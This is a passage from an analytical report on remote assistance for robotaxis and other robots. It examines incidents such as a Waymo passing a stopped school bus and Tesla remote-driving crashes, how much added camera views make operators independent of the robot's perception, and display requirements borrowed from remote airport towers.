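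Those teammates provided a second view, which a robotaxi operator gets only if a passenger or someone at the scene can help. The study analyzed communication in one drill and did not compare displays. It also could not show whether an operator catches perception software's mistakes, because people controlled the robots remotely.

### Human and robot errors on the same scenes

*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* comes closest to such a test. Fifteen licensed drivers took over a simulated car through the console of a surgical robot, which restricted their view. The researchers varied whether the car's alarm was true or false and whether another car was approaching in the other lane. This tests how people respond when a machine is wrong, but the researchers scripted the errors. A false alarm also brings the person to the controls, whereas a missed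 hazard may not.

In their published results, none of these studies compares people's errors with those of a real perception system on the same driving or robot-arm scenes. The paired results discussed earlier come from still photographs and mammograms. The conditional miss rate for remote operators is therefore unknown, and so is how much a better display improves it.

An average error rate cannot fill this gap, because the robot's misses are too rare to change it noticeably. A setup like the one in Las Vegas could supply the missing data. If the automated system ran without controlling the car while a person drove remotely, researchers could compare what each had missed, using the safety driver's view through the windshield as a separate check. They would also have to record hazards that caused no intervention, since a pedestrian both had missed might step back onto the curb.

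## What do crashes and violations involving remote operators show?

Incidents on public roads could supply evidence that the experiments lack, since they involve working operators and real perception software facing the same hazard. An incident shows shared blindness only if the robot failed to sense the hazard and the operator's view did not show it either. It also matters whether the operator was relying on the robot or the robot on the operator, because overruling a robot that has stopped correctly is a different mistake from trusting one that has missed something. The companies hold most of the evidence on these points and have published little of it.

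### A school bus in Austin

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one remote operator's mistake in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. While it waited, three cars passed the bus in the adjacent lane, and the Waymo sent its remote center the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No," and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind it followed, and nobody crashed.

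The Waymo's software detected the hazard well enough to stop and send the operator the right question. The failure was therefore the operator's wrong clearance after a correct stop, rather than a missed detection by the robot. The car accepted the operator's answer, although Waymo later told Markey that its software can reject an operator's suggestions.

The agent's view has not been made public. The weather was clear and the sun was up, so neither fog nor darkness hid the bus. A frozen image might have hidden it, and the three cars that drove between the Waymo and the bus might have blocked it briefly. Flashing lights can look dark in a single frame, but the stop arms stayed out the whole time, so a current, unobstructed picture should have shown them. The agent more likely misread a usable picture or barely looked at it, though the NTSB has not established this.

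The wording of the prompt may have contributed because it combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. If most vehicles that trigger this prompt are city buses or school buses with their signals off, agents will also get used to answering no.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, asks whether the agent lacked a US driver's license or received outdated information over a slow connection. Neither explanation seems likely. Waymo lets only agents based overseas work with just a foreign license, and this one was in Michigan. The delay from a US center is usually a fraction of a second, but the stop arms were out long enough for several cars to pass.

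Five people driving their own cars, with a direct view through their windshields, also passed the bus. According to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), the Austin school district recorded thousands of such violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. The figure does not measure perception, because some of those drivers may have seen the signals and ignored them, but it suggests that people are fairly unreliable safeguards even with a perfect view of a school bus.

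School Bus Fleet's headline goes further than the evidence, because the NTSB called the information it released on March 3, 2026 preliminary and had not determined a probable cause. The NTSB describes a remote agent's answer only for the January 12 case, not for a separate one on January 14, in which a Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route. Waymo cars had reportedly passed stopped school buses in Austin more than 20 times that school year, and in December 2025 the company had announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars. In some of the other cases, the car may have passed the bus without requesting remote help, so the error would have been the robot's alone. School Bus Fleet also reports that Waymo was working with the district on tests of stop-arm lighting patterns, so the company evidently thought its software could handle them better.

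### A red light in January 2024

In an earlier incident, in January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light because a remote operator had given it an incorrect command, according to Koopman. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car entering the intersection. No injuries were reported. Koopman cites a Forbes article for the operator's role, but does not say how the software had interpreted the signal or what the operator's screen showed.

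Those details would show what kind of failure this was. If the light was plainly red in the video, the operator made an ordinary error, probably like the one in Austin. If low sun had washed out the signal, neither the car nor the operator may have been able to tell its color from the same camera images.

### Tesla's remote drivers

The newsletter writer Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 43 robotaxi crashes that Tesla had reported since July 2025, including five in which a remote operator was driving. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, quotes Tesla's filings on the two most recent of those five.

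| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed | Before the operator took over | Did Tesla mark the operator as remote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph | The car had stopped and would not go forward | No |
| January 2026, Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph | The car had stopped and the safety monitor wanted help with navigation | No |
| May 2026, Houston | "Hidden tree stump" | 2 mph | The car had stopped on a dead-end street | Yes |
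| August 2026, Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph | The car had stopped between the SUV and a concrete mixer | Yes |
| August 2026, Austin | Dumpster in an alley | About 1 mph | Tesla gave no reason for the takeover | Yes |

The damage was light. The only reported injuries were minor ones to the safety monitor (an employee who rides in the car) in the July 2025 crash, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*.

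A fence and a barricade are large objects, so shared blindness is not the obvious explanation for the first two crashes. Darkness may have contributed to the second. NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) gives the time as 03:44, and a poorly lit barricade could be faint on camera, though barricades usually carry reflective stripes. Both cars crashed even though the safety monitor, who had asked for the help, could see the street directly. This second view would be of little use unless the monitor could warn the operator or stop the car in time, and Tesla's accounts do not state whether the monitor tried to do either.

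Connection delay could have contributed at those speeds. In 300 milliseconds, a car travels 1.2 meters at 9 miles per hour, but only about 5 centimeters at 0.4 miles per hour, the speed of the Dallas crash. Five centimeters matters only in a very tight gap, which may have been the case in Dallas. Tesla did not give Markey's office a figure for its delay, so nobody outside the company can work out how much of the error it caused.

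In Dallas, the software had probably detected the vehicles on either side, since the car had stopped between them. The operator then apparently misjudged the gap. If so, waiting was correct and the operator introduced the error, as in Austin.

An operator who approves a plan is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but when the operator drives remotely, the software may be the only check on the operator's own mistakes. Motorhead points out that Tesla reported all five crashes with its automated system "verified engaged." If this means that the software was monitoring the road and could have braked, both the operator and the software failed in each collision. But the label may mean only that the system had been on shortly before, in which case the operator was driving without a check. The crash reports do not show which meaning is correct, so it is unclear whether the five crashes count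 as joint failures.

### The hidden stump in Houston

Of the five crashes, the one in Houston comes closest to a case where the car and the remote operator both failed to see the same obstacle. In its narrative for NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), Tesla wrote that the car was receiving remote support to get out of a dead-end road when it "entered a grassy slope." As the operator continued to recover the car, "they made contact with a hidden tree stump." The car carried no passenger who might have noticed the stump. The form lists clear weather and a time of 14:26, so darkness was not the cause.

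The car's cameras may have missed the low stump because long grass covered it or because it was in a blind zone close to the bumper. In either case, the stump would have been missing from both the software's input and the operator's screen. Fog or rain did not degrade the picture, and nothing in the report suggests glare, which NHTSA is investigating in Tesla's driver-assistance system.

However, the case for shared blindness depends mainly on the word "hidden," which Tesla chose after the crash and did not explain. The stump may have been visible in a side camera that the operator did not have open. Compression may have blurred it into the grass in the operator's video while it remained distinct in the original image. Or the software may have detected it but had no way to warn the operator. In each case, the stump would have been hidden from the operator but not from the robot. But if the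 grass was thick enough, a driver in the car might also have hit the stump, and the crash would reveal little about remote operation in particular.

It is also unclear whether the operator or the software was driving. Tesla's narrative refers to a "remote assistance operator" and to a system "being supported remotely," which suggests the operator was advising. But Tesla entered the operator type as "Remote (Commercial / Test)," and both Motorhead and Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* treat the case as remote driving. If the operator was only advising, the software planned the path across the slope and also missed the stump, which would make this a joint miss. If the operator was steering, the software may have had no control over the path, and its perception went untested.

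Tesla's report to NHTSA does not include the recorded camera images, the software's list of detected objects, or a copy of the operator's screen. Without them, readers cannot tell whether the stump was visible to the cameras, whether the software detected it, or what the operator was shown. The stump is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed example of a hazard that neither the robot nor the operator could see.

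### Two chains and no request

Two Tesla crashes with no reported operator resemble the invented Motional case involving a chain more closely than Houston does. In May 2026, a Tesla in Dallas turned into a parking lot entrance at 5 miles per hour and hit what the company called "a thin metal chain that was blocking the entrance." Electrek notes that a Tesla in Austin hit a chain the same way at 6 miles per hour in September 2025.

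The software apparently mistook both entrances for open road or recognized the chains too late. Electrek's account mentions no request for help in either case. If there was none, a remote operator had no chance to intervene, as with the Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. An operator who was already watching might have spotted the chain, or might also have mistaken the entrance for open road. The crashes do confirm that a robot can drive into a thin obstacle as if the way were clear.

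### What the records leave out

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies in a letter how often their operators step in to help, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office. Without that number, we can't calculate how often takeovers by Tesla's operators end in a crash. Five crashes would be 1 in 10 takeovers if the operators had taken over 50 times, but 1 in 1,000 if they had taken over 5,000 times.

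Lambert writes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is true, but almost inevitable, because a takeover that frees a stranded car without hitting anything does not lead to a crash report.

The same gap prevents anyone from calculating the conditional miss rate. In the worked example, if every miss brings a request, the operator catches 760 of the robot's 1,000 missed hazards and overlooks 240. If each of those 240 led to a crash, the public record would contain 240 crashes and none of the 760 rescues, and a reader could easily conclude that operators never help. Operators with a risk reduction factor of 20 instead of 4.2 would overlook only 50 of every 1,000, but their fleet would also report 240 crashes if it met 4.8 times as many hazards. Telling the two fleets apart would require knowing how many hazards each fleet's robots missed, including those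 the operators caught.

Crash reports are also hard to compare between companies, because a car that crashes after bad advice from a remote operator is still driving itself, and the company can report the crash without mentioning the advice. Motorhead found no description of a remote operator driving at the time of a crash in more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox had filed since 2021. That fits the companies' statements that their operators do not drive, but it is much weaker evidence that the operators' advice is safe.

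Even remote driving can be hard to find in the data. Tesla left the operator field at "None" for the January 2026 barricade crash, although its narrative describes a teleoperator taking control. Electrek reports that Tesla also redacted all its narratives as confidential until May 2026, and that it was the only robotaxi company to do so. Before then, a search of the public data would have shown no sign of an operator in either of the first two crashes. The short narratives Tesla has since released describe the movement and the impact in a few sentences, but omit the display, the delay and how long the operator had been looking.

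NHTSA's reporting order covers only motor vehicle crashes. It would not capture violations, near misses, or a household humanoid knocking over a child while a remote operator was working its arms. The Austin mistake caused no crash. It became known in a city where the school district reports vehicles that pass its buses, and the bus had outside cameras, including on its stop arms. If an operator gives the same wrong answer about an ordinary crosswalk and the pedestrian jumps back, usually no outside camera will record it, and only the company will have footage.

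## Which added views make the operator more independent?

Video from the Austin school bus's outside cameras would have given the Waymo agent in Michigan a second view, because the car's perception system did not use those cameras. A second view can remove some of the causes that hide a hazard from both robot and operator. Which causes it removes depends on where the new sensor is and what it shares with the robot.

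The table shows typical arrangements. The last column lists only causes that can mislead the robot as well.

| Second view | Sensor and position | Power and computer | Network and display | Causes that remain shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate camera on the robot | New camera, almost the same position | Usually the robot's | Robot's modem, operator's usual screen | Fog, glare, darkness, obstacles, faults in the robot's power or computer |
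| Different kind of sensor on the robot | New type of signal, same position | Usually the robot's | Robot's modem, usual screen | Obstacles, some weather and light, faults in the robot's power or computer |
| Fixed camera in a street or building | New camera, new position | Mains power, own computer | Separate line, usual screen | Thick fog, darkness, a power cut that also puts out the street lights |
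| Second robot or drone | New camera, movable position | Its own, unless a cable joins the two | Often the same mobile network, usual screen | Thick fog, darkness, design faults if both are the same model |
| Person on site | Human eyes, often a new position | None | Phone or intercom | Thick fog, darkness, obstacles if the person sits in the vehicle |

A network or display fault can take away both of the operator's views while the robot's perception still works. This happens, for example, if the new video travels through the robot's modem and the connection drops. Sharing power or a computer with the robot is worse, because one fault can impair the robot's perception and both views at once.

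The robot's own lidar points do not give the operator an independent view, even if the operator previously had only video, because a lidar fault can still mislead both the robot and the operator.

### A new sensor in the same place

A second camera beside the first protects against faults confined to one camera. If a stone cracks the first lens or mud covers it, the second still shows the street. Fog affects both, because it scatters the light from a cyclist before that light reaches either lens.

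An obstacle that blocks one camera's view also blocks the view of a second camera mounted close to it. Suppose a child stands 2 meters beyond the far end of a parked van and 1 meter in from the line of its street side. A camera 10 meters short of the van's far end would have to be at least 5 meters out from the van's side to see the child. Mounting a second camera 20 centimeters from the first makes practically no difference.

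A camera chosen for the operator can help more if it is much higher or lower than the robot's own cameras. The vehicle that Kuczma and colleagues tested had its three cameras only 60 centimeters above the ground, in a layout that mainly served autonomous navigation. A roof camera could see over a parked car that blocks all three, and a camera under the bumper might have shown the stump in Houston.

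A different kind of sensor can work in conditions where an ordinary camera fails. A thermal camera, for example, picks up a pedestrian's body heat in the dark. But two sensors that work differently can still share a weakness. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined this in Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu that combines camera and lidar data. The researchers simulated 100 traffic scenarios for each sensor fault and repeated the set ten times. They counted collisions, traffic offenses, blocking other road users and failing to arrive as violations.

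Mist on the camera lens caused an average of only 0.2 violations per 100 scenarios, presumably because the lidar compensated for the less sharp image. Overexposing the camera caused 28, and strong light on the lidar caused 66. Violations were significantly more frequent when strong light hit both sensors at once, since neither could compensate for the other.

The researchers then shone a powerful flashlight at the camera and lidar of a real vehicle, with cardboard boxes standing in for road users. On average, 92% of the violations they had selected from the simulation recurred. They replayed only cases that had already gone wrong, so this is not a general failure rate. The result does suggest that adding lidar for the operator would help less with strong light than with a dirty lens.

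Sensors on one robot can also fail together in good weather. Possenti and colleagues list faults that can affect cameras, lidar and radar alike, including vibration that shifts their mountings, wrong timestamps and a crash of the software that passes on their data. They also describe combined faults, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters light. These combinations may look like ordinary changes in the scene and so escape automatic monitoring. However, they were derived from single faults rather than from recorded cases.

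### Plain video beside the processed view

Some operators see mainly a 3D scene or video covered with detection boxes. Adding plain video from the robot's camera shows them what the camera captured but the software left out, and this is easy to do when the camera is already there. But because the video comes from the robot's own camera, it can't reveal a child behind a van or a cyclist lost in glare.

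Gottschalk and colleagues point out that a design in which one neural network merges all the sensor data has no redundancy. If the operator sees only that network's output, having several kinds of sensor on the robot adds little independence. Separate camera and lidar displays would let the operator notice when one shows something missing from the merged output.

Even "raw" video has usually passed through an image signal processor, the part of a camera that turns sensor readings into a picture, correcting color and removing noise. Faults there reach both the perception software and the operator. In the Apollo tests, a reddish tint made the software mistake a green traffic light for red, so the car stopped. A yellowish tint made it mistake a yellow light for green, so the car drove on. An operator would see the same tint but could work out the signal from the position of the lit lamp, as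 many color-blind drivers do.

Plain video should supplement the processed view rather than replace it. *Case for Vehicle-Edge Collaborative Multi-Sensor Data Fusion for Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* argues that video alone is often insufficient because of hidden objects, ambiguous depth and poor light. One compromise is to show the plain video for a few seconds before the boxes appear, so the operator searches the scene before learning what the software found. The mammography results suggest this could work, but a developer would have to test it on driving scenes.

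### Cameras in streets and buildings

A camera on a lamp post can see what a parked van hides from a car. *MSight* (2023), which describes a roadside perception system, notes that elevated cameras and lidar often have unobstructed views. A camera facing away from the sun may also get a clear picture of a cyclist who is invisible from the car because of glare.

An added camera can help even in fog if it is closer to the hazard. Possenti and colleagues' fog routines use a standard relation in which visibility is the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 2%. If visibility is 50 meters, a pedestrian keeps about 46% of their contrast at 10 meters but only about 4% at 40 meters. A camera 10 meters from a crosswalk could therefore show a pedestrian whom a car 40 meters away can barely detect.

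How much independence a roadside camera gives the operator depends on what the roadside system sends. *Know What, Know Why* (2025) describes a field demonstration in which a roadside camera with its own detection software warned a driver of a pedestrian hidden by an obstacle. The roadside unit sent a compact description, which software in the car used to reconstruct an image of the pedestrian. The software then laid this image over live video of the road, making the obstacle seem transparent to the driver.

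The demonstration involved a driver in the car, but the same display could serve a remote operator. It shows only the pedestrians that the roadside software detects. Seeing the video would also let the operator look for any pedestrians the software missed.

A person on site can provide a new viewpoint without added sensors. Someone across the street, for example, may see a child behind a van. But the operator cannot count on anyone being there, paying attention or having a quick way to give a warning.

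### Robots that watch other robots

After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in 2011, operators sent in pairs of small tracked robots called PackBots. One PackBot filmed the other so that the second robot's operator could work door handles and valves faster (Dufek, Xiao and Murphy, 2020, *Best Viewpoints for External Robots or Sensors Assisting Other Robots*). Operators also used another robot, a Talon, to check whether a remotely controlled loader had scooped up a full bucket of dirt to cover radioactive material, according to Murphy's project page of the same title. People controlled all these robots, so the second view made up for a poor onboard camera rather than checking perception software.

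The project page also describes a 2014 failure in which the operator had no second view. An experienced operator declined to use an assistant robot and could not see that a Warrior robot, which cost more than $500,000, was about to attempt something it could not complete. The damaged robot weighed 150 kilograms, too much to remove in one piece, and it blocked other robots until one of them could be modified to dismantle it.

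A second robot can also be a hazard. At the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, an underwater robot had just placed a cap on the leak when it bumped into the robot observing it and careened into the cap. Crews took several days to remove, repair and reinstall the cap.

The Japanese Atomic Energy Agency told Murphy's group that operators constantly try to avoid using assistant robots, despite their advantages. Two operators find it hard to coordinate the view, while one operator running both robots gets frustrated. Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2019) therefore automated the assistant in *Autonomous Visual Assistance for Robot Operations Using a Tethered UAV*. Their drone flies on a cable and positions itself, so the two robots need only one operator.

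The cable could have let a single power fault disable both the drone's camera and the ground robot's. *Risk-aware Path and Motion Planning for a Tethered Aerial Visual Assistant* (2020) describes a plan for the drone to draw power from the ground robot's battery. In the demonstration, the drone used its own battery because nobody had yet built the power-sharing hardware.

#### How much the viewpoint matters

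Dufek and colleagues measured the effect of viewpoint with 31 expert robot operators in a simulator. The screen showed a large external view and a small one from the robot's forward camera. The external camera had 30 possible positions, each 1.5 meters from the task. Each operator did four tasks from five positions. The researchers then grouped neighboring positions with similar results and compared good groups with bad ones.

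| Task | Errors per run, bad view | Errors per run, best view | Time, bad view | Time, best view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a cube without hitting its neighbors | 0.61 | 0.08 | 24.6 s | 21.1 s |
| Drive through a gap | 1.2 | 0 | 26.7 s | 20.5 s |
| Pick up a cylinder and drop it in a bin | 0.5 | 0 | 48.8 s | 29.6 s |
| Cross a ridge without falling | 5 | 0 | 57.0 s | 23.5 s |

The differences are large but probably exaggerated. Only one run from the worst position remained in the ridge data, and the best group for picking up the cylinder contained only five runs. The researchers also used the same runs to find the best and worst groups and to measure the gap between them, so chance differences widened it.

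The experiment shows that some external viewpoints are much better than others. Because every participant had an external view, it cannot show how much better an external view is than none. The errors in the experiment were collisions and falls, which differ from overlooking a hazard.

The best camera position varied with the task. For touching the cube, good positions covered 77% of the hemisphere around the robot, so most fixed camera positions would work. For picking up the cylinder, the best positions covered only 7%. Driving up to a door, reaching for the handle, turning it and passing through may each require a different view, which favors a movable camera over a fixed one.

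### Watching a robot's hands

Extra views have had mixed results in remote handling of objects, partly because they help only when the first view lacks something. In *ViewVR* (2025), operators succeeded in 78% of attempts when they could move the robot's head camera, compared with 63% when it was fixed, but they also reported more mental demand, effort and frustration with the movable camera. In the hardest task, the wrist camera was too close to show the target container, and the robot's joints often blocked part of the head camera's view. The designers therefore plan to add a third camera.

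*Now You Feel It, Now You See Me* (2026) tested two ways to show operators the parts of objects hidden by the robot's hand. Both used a digital twin, a computer model of the robot and its task. One drew the hidden parts as if the hand were transparent, and the other gave the operator a movable virtual camera. In 168 trials of a box-lifting task, people succeeded in 80% of attempts with the transparent drawing, 75% with the virtual camera and 59% with neither. These figures pool trials with and without a display of contact forces.

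The virtual camera is useful for viewing a known box, but it does not observe anything new. Only a real camera, such as one on the other side of the table, could show a child's finger that is missing from the model.

Extra cameras do not always help a robot's own software. *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views* (2026) added a head camera to robots whose wide-angle wrist cameras already showed the object, the grippers and the goal. The added view had no consistent benefit. In one task, the robot finished more often but took more steps and did the work less well. An operator might benefit more from the head camera, particularly if it showed people outside the wrist cameras' view. A test of task success would not measure that benefit.

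### The second view in the worked example

In the worked example, 200 of the robot's 1,000 misses have a cause that also hides the hazard from the operator. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of these come from dirt or faults affecting one camera, 100 from obstacles and blind zones, and 50 from fog or darkness. Suppose also that a suitable second view always makes the hazard clearly visible, so the operator misses 1 in 20, as with any other good view.

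| Added view | Shared causes it removes | Shared-cause share | Factor if every miss brings a request | Factor if 60% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Second camera beside the first | Dirt and camera faults | 15% | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Thermal camera or radar in the same place | Dirt and camera faults, fog and darkness | 10% | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| Street camera with a different viewpoint | Dirt and camera faults, obstacles | 5% | 10.3 | 2.2 |
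| Street camera plus thermal camera or radar | All of them | 0% | 20 | 2.3 |

The street camera does better than the thermal camera here because obstacles cause more of the misses in the example than fog does. The opposite might be true for a fleet on open, foggy highways, so a developer should find out what causes its robots' misses before buying equipment.

The factors in the last column barely rise, because nobody opens the new view in the 400 cases without a request. A separate detector on the street camera that could alert the operator would help in some of those cases.

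The benefit also depends on camera coverage. If street cameras cover the places where half of the robot's misses occur, the overall shared-cause share falls to 12.5%. If every miss leads to a request, the factor is then 5.9, compared with 10.3 for full coverage.

### When the robot uses or selects the new view

A company that pays for street cameras will probably want its robots to use them too. *MSight*, for instance, is meant to supply data to connected automated vehicles. Once the robot's perception system uses the feed, the operator can no longer treat it as an independent view, because a fault in the feed can mislead both the robot and the operator.

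Sharing the street camera's feed with the robot may still make the fleet safer. Suppose the robot then detects all 150 hazards that the camera newly reveals, so it misses 850 hazards instead of 1,000. If every miss brings a request, the operator overlooks 90 of them, compared with about 98 when only the operator had the feed. Eight new joint misses would cancel this gain, for example if frozen street video led the robot to enter lanes it would otherwise have avoided.

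The balance changes when robots request help less reliably. If they request it for only 60% of misses, sharing the feed reduces joint misses from about 459 to 394, and about 65 new joint misses would cancel that benefit. A developer whose robots often fail to ask for help may therefore do better by sharing the feed, as long as it stops counting the feed as independent.

The operator can also lose independence if the robot's software selects the view. If a program opens the street camera only when the car detects something nearby, the camera will stay closed when the car misses a child behind a van. A drone that positions itself to film the robot's gripper may show a cup clearly but miss a person approaching from behind. Opening the view at every intersection, as Serve does with its robots' video, avoids this problem. The operator should also be able to choose the view.

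### Bandwidth, attention and disagreement

Each added view needs network capacity and the operator's time. Four videos at 2 megabits per second each, one of the rates in the simulator study by Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, need 8 megabits per second. If they all pass through the robot's modem and the connection can't carry that much, each picture has to be coarser. A street camera with its own line avoids this problem, but somebody has to install and maintain it, and fitting every intersection with lidar or radar as well would cost much more.

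An operator may also ignore a view that is on the screen. In the styrofoam-cutting study by Ramos and colleagues, people mostly watched the side and robot-mounted cameras and paid little attention to the front camera and the virtual model. Some collisions happened because they lost track of the surroundings. Thirteen people compared an interface showing all the cameras at once with one showing a single selected camera. They found the single view more frustrating, but their performance did not differ significantly between the two. With so few participants, the test could reliably detect only very large effects.

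*CaFe-TeleVision* (2025) favors opening extra views on demand over keeping them all on the screen, and reports the lowest workload for its own on-demand system. This is compatible with the cutting study's finding, because people in that study found it cumbersome to select a camera by clicking on a 3D model. But an operator who suspects nothing has little reason to open an extra view, which weakens on-demand views as a safety measure.

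Views can also disagree. A pedestrian may appear in the street camera but not in the car's video because a van is in the way, one feed is half a second older, or the operator has matched the street camera to the wrong lane. Requiring both views to show a hazard would mean ignoring the pedestrian behind the van. Keeping the robot stopped until the operator can explain the difference is safer but causes more unnecessary waiting. If each view independently falsely shows a hazard in 2% of clear scenes, the robot will wait in about 4% of them.

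In homes, privacy may matter more than bandwidth. A fixed kitchen camera could show what a humanoid's hand hides, but it might also record the family when the robot is idle. A shutter that opens only during remote sessions would limit this recording, and a depth sensor could show where people are without capturing recognizable faces. A resident could also check the room and tell the operator that nobody is near the stove, but a child may walk in a minute later.

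## What protects people when the operator has no second view?

Most robots have no street camera or second robot nearby to give their operators a second view. The companies mainly respond to the risk of bad advice by saying that the robot checks the advice and refuses anything unsafe.

### Refusing unsafe advice

In its letter to Markey, Waymo wrote that it designs its cars to refuse unsafe path suggestions and confirms with every software release that they do. It pointed to a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter the path. Motional said that its car, for example, will not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path, whatever the operator suggests. Zoox went further and wrote that even if an operator's picture or sound is out of date, its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk."

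A robotaxi can check the operator's guidance only against its own estimate of its surroundings, so it will accept a path across a chain it has missed. In the worked example, the robot and the operator both miss 240 hazards. The check helps with any of these only if the robot detects the hazard later, perhaps at closer range.

The check works well against mistakes that only the operator makes. The operator may click on the wrong spot, misjudge a blurred picture or approve a lane change two seconds before a cyclist pulls out. A car that sees the cyclist can wait. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an operator answers, so the software evidently keeps reassessing the scene. May Mobility also blocks expired commands, so an old approval can't take effect after conditions have changed. None of the seven companies told Markey how often its vehicles refuse advice.

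A robot may also accept bad advice about a hazard it has detected if it relies on the operator to answer the decisive question, as the Waymo in Austin did with the school bus's signals.

Similar checks exist for remote driving. *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (Saparia, Schimpe and Ferranti, 2021) describes an onboard controller that follows the operator's steering and speed commands but departs from them to avoid a collision. The controller penalizes paths more the closer they come to obstacles, then looks for a path with a low penalty that stays close to the operator's commands. The penalty is a sum over a list of known obstacles, so an obstacle missing from the list adds nothing to it. Saparia and colleagues tested the controller in simulation with a simulated operator.

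*How direct control enables safer teleoperation of autonomous vehicles* (Rosenzweig, 2021) describes a commercial system from the teleoperation company Ottopia that brakes for an obstacle regardless of what the operator does. Rosenzweig, who runs the company, calls this protection independent of the operator's skill. That is fair, but the system gets its information from the vehicle's own sensors, so it is not independent of the robot's perception.

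### Making a bad picture obvious

If the operator can't get a better view, the robot can at least warn that the current one is unreliable. The operator can then withhold permission to move, even without knowing what is hidden.

A timestamp shows the age of a picture if the camera adds it at capture. If software adds it when the picture is sent, a frozen camera's old image gets a new time with every transmission. Software can also compare successive raw frames. Sensor noise makes them differ slightly even when nothing in the scene moves, so identical frames suggest a freeze. The comparison has to come before compression, which can remove the noise. A fault that replays several seconds of old video would pass this test, but a check of capture times would detect it.

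Dirt on a lens stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves past, so software can look for patches that do not change as the robot drives. The software can also detect glare by counting pixels at their maximum value. On a mapped street, it can estimate visibility by checking whether a known lane marking is still recognizable at 50 meters. Warnings that the camera's view is degraded can fail or come too late, as they did in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating.

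Blind zones need a different kind of warning because the picture around them may be perfect. The display can shade every area that no sensor covers. The strip next to the bumper is easy to shade because its position on the display never changes. The area hidden by a parked van depends on the scene, so the software has to detect the van before it can shade the space behind it. Shading stops the operator from mistaking unseen ground for empty ground, although it cannot reveal a child there.

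A warning is more dependable if it also blocks the "proceed" button. Otherwise, an operator who has seen many false warnings may learn to ignore them.

### Requirements for remote airport towers

Aviation regulators have written detailed guidance for people who have to rely on a camera picture. In a remote tower, air traffic controllers watch an airport on screens instead of through windows. *Guidance Material on remote aerodrome traffic services* (2023), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), recommends that the system enable controllers to detect a corrupt, frozen or excessively delayed image. It also recommends marking breaks in the panorama clearly, so that the picture does not give a false impression of the airfield.

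The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives numerical values for such requirements in *Remote Tower (RT) Systems Minimum Functional and Performance Requirements for Non-federal Applications* (2024), which covers smaller airports with a single runway. The right-hand column below extends these rules to robots, which the FAA does not do.

| FAA requirement | What it could prevent in remote operation |
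|---|---|
| An event appears on screen within one second | An operator approving a path from an old picture |
| Images joined from several cameras date from the same moment, give or take one frame | A cyclist disappearing where two camera views meet |
| A visible and an audible alarm start within one second of a failure that makes the display dangerously misleading | An operator trusting a frozen image |
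| The main display always shows whether the system is working normally | An operator overlooking a fault that began before the request |
| The chance of an undetected failure of this kind is at most 3 in 100,000 in any two minutes | Reliance on a monitor that misses too many faults |

After an alarm, controllers must stop using the system unless the airport has a contingency plan that covers the fault. For a robot, the equivalent would be withdrawing permission to move as soon as the picture fails.

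The FAA also describes tests that a robot developer could copy. To measure delay, testers synchronize two clocks, put one in front of the camera and the other beside the operator's screen, and photograph the screen and the second clock together. The delay is the difference between the two displayed times plus the interval between frames. They sample pictures for at least five minutes with the network at its busiest, and the longest delay must not exceed the limit. To test the alarms, they cause a fault for each monitor to detect, then time how long the warning takes.

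The numbers do not transfer as easily. One second may be acceptable for watching a distant aircraft, but a pedestrian can walk more than a meter in that time. The permitted rate of undetected failures is about one in 1,100 hours of operation. At that rate, if 70 remote operators, roughly the number Waymo has on duty, watched such displays continuously, one of them would see a misleading picture without an alarm about every 16 hours.

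A rule about malfunctions also doesn't fit fog and glare well, since a camera that shows white glare may be working as designed. EASA addresses these conditions separately, recommending equipment to limit the effects of low sun, rain, ice and insects, and procedures for cleaning cameras at short notice. It also warns that some cameras make dusk look brighter than it is, so controllers may not realize that darkness has fallen. A robot's operator could make the same mistake and assume that approaching drivers can see a delivery robot in a crosswalk.

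These tower rules are detailed but not fully settled. EASA's text is guidance and leaves many limits to each airport's safety assessment, and the FAA's *Digital Tower (DT) Systems* page still lists the US requirements as a draft within a pilot program. Controllers can also get information from pilots by radio, a source that the operator of a robot with no one aboard lacks.

### Stopping and permission to move

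An operator with a blank screen can still sensibly tell a robot to stop, but needs evidence that the path is clear before telling it to go. The two commands need different rules because an unnecessary stop usually wastes time, while a mistaken command to go can injure someone.

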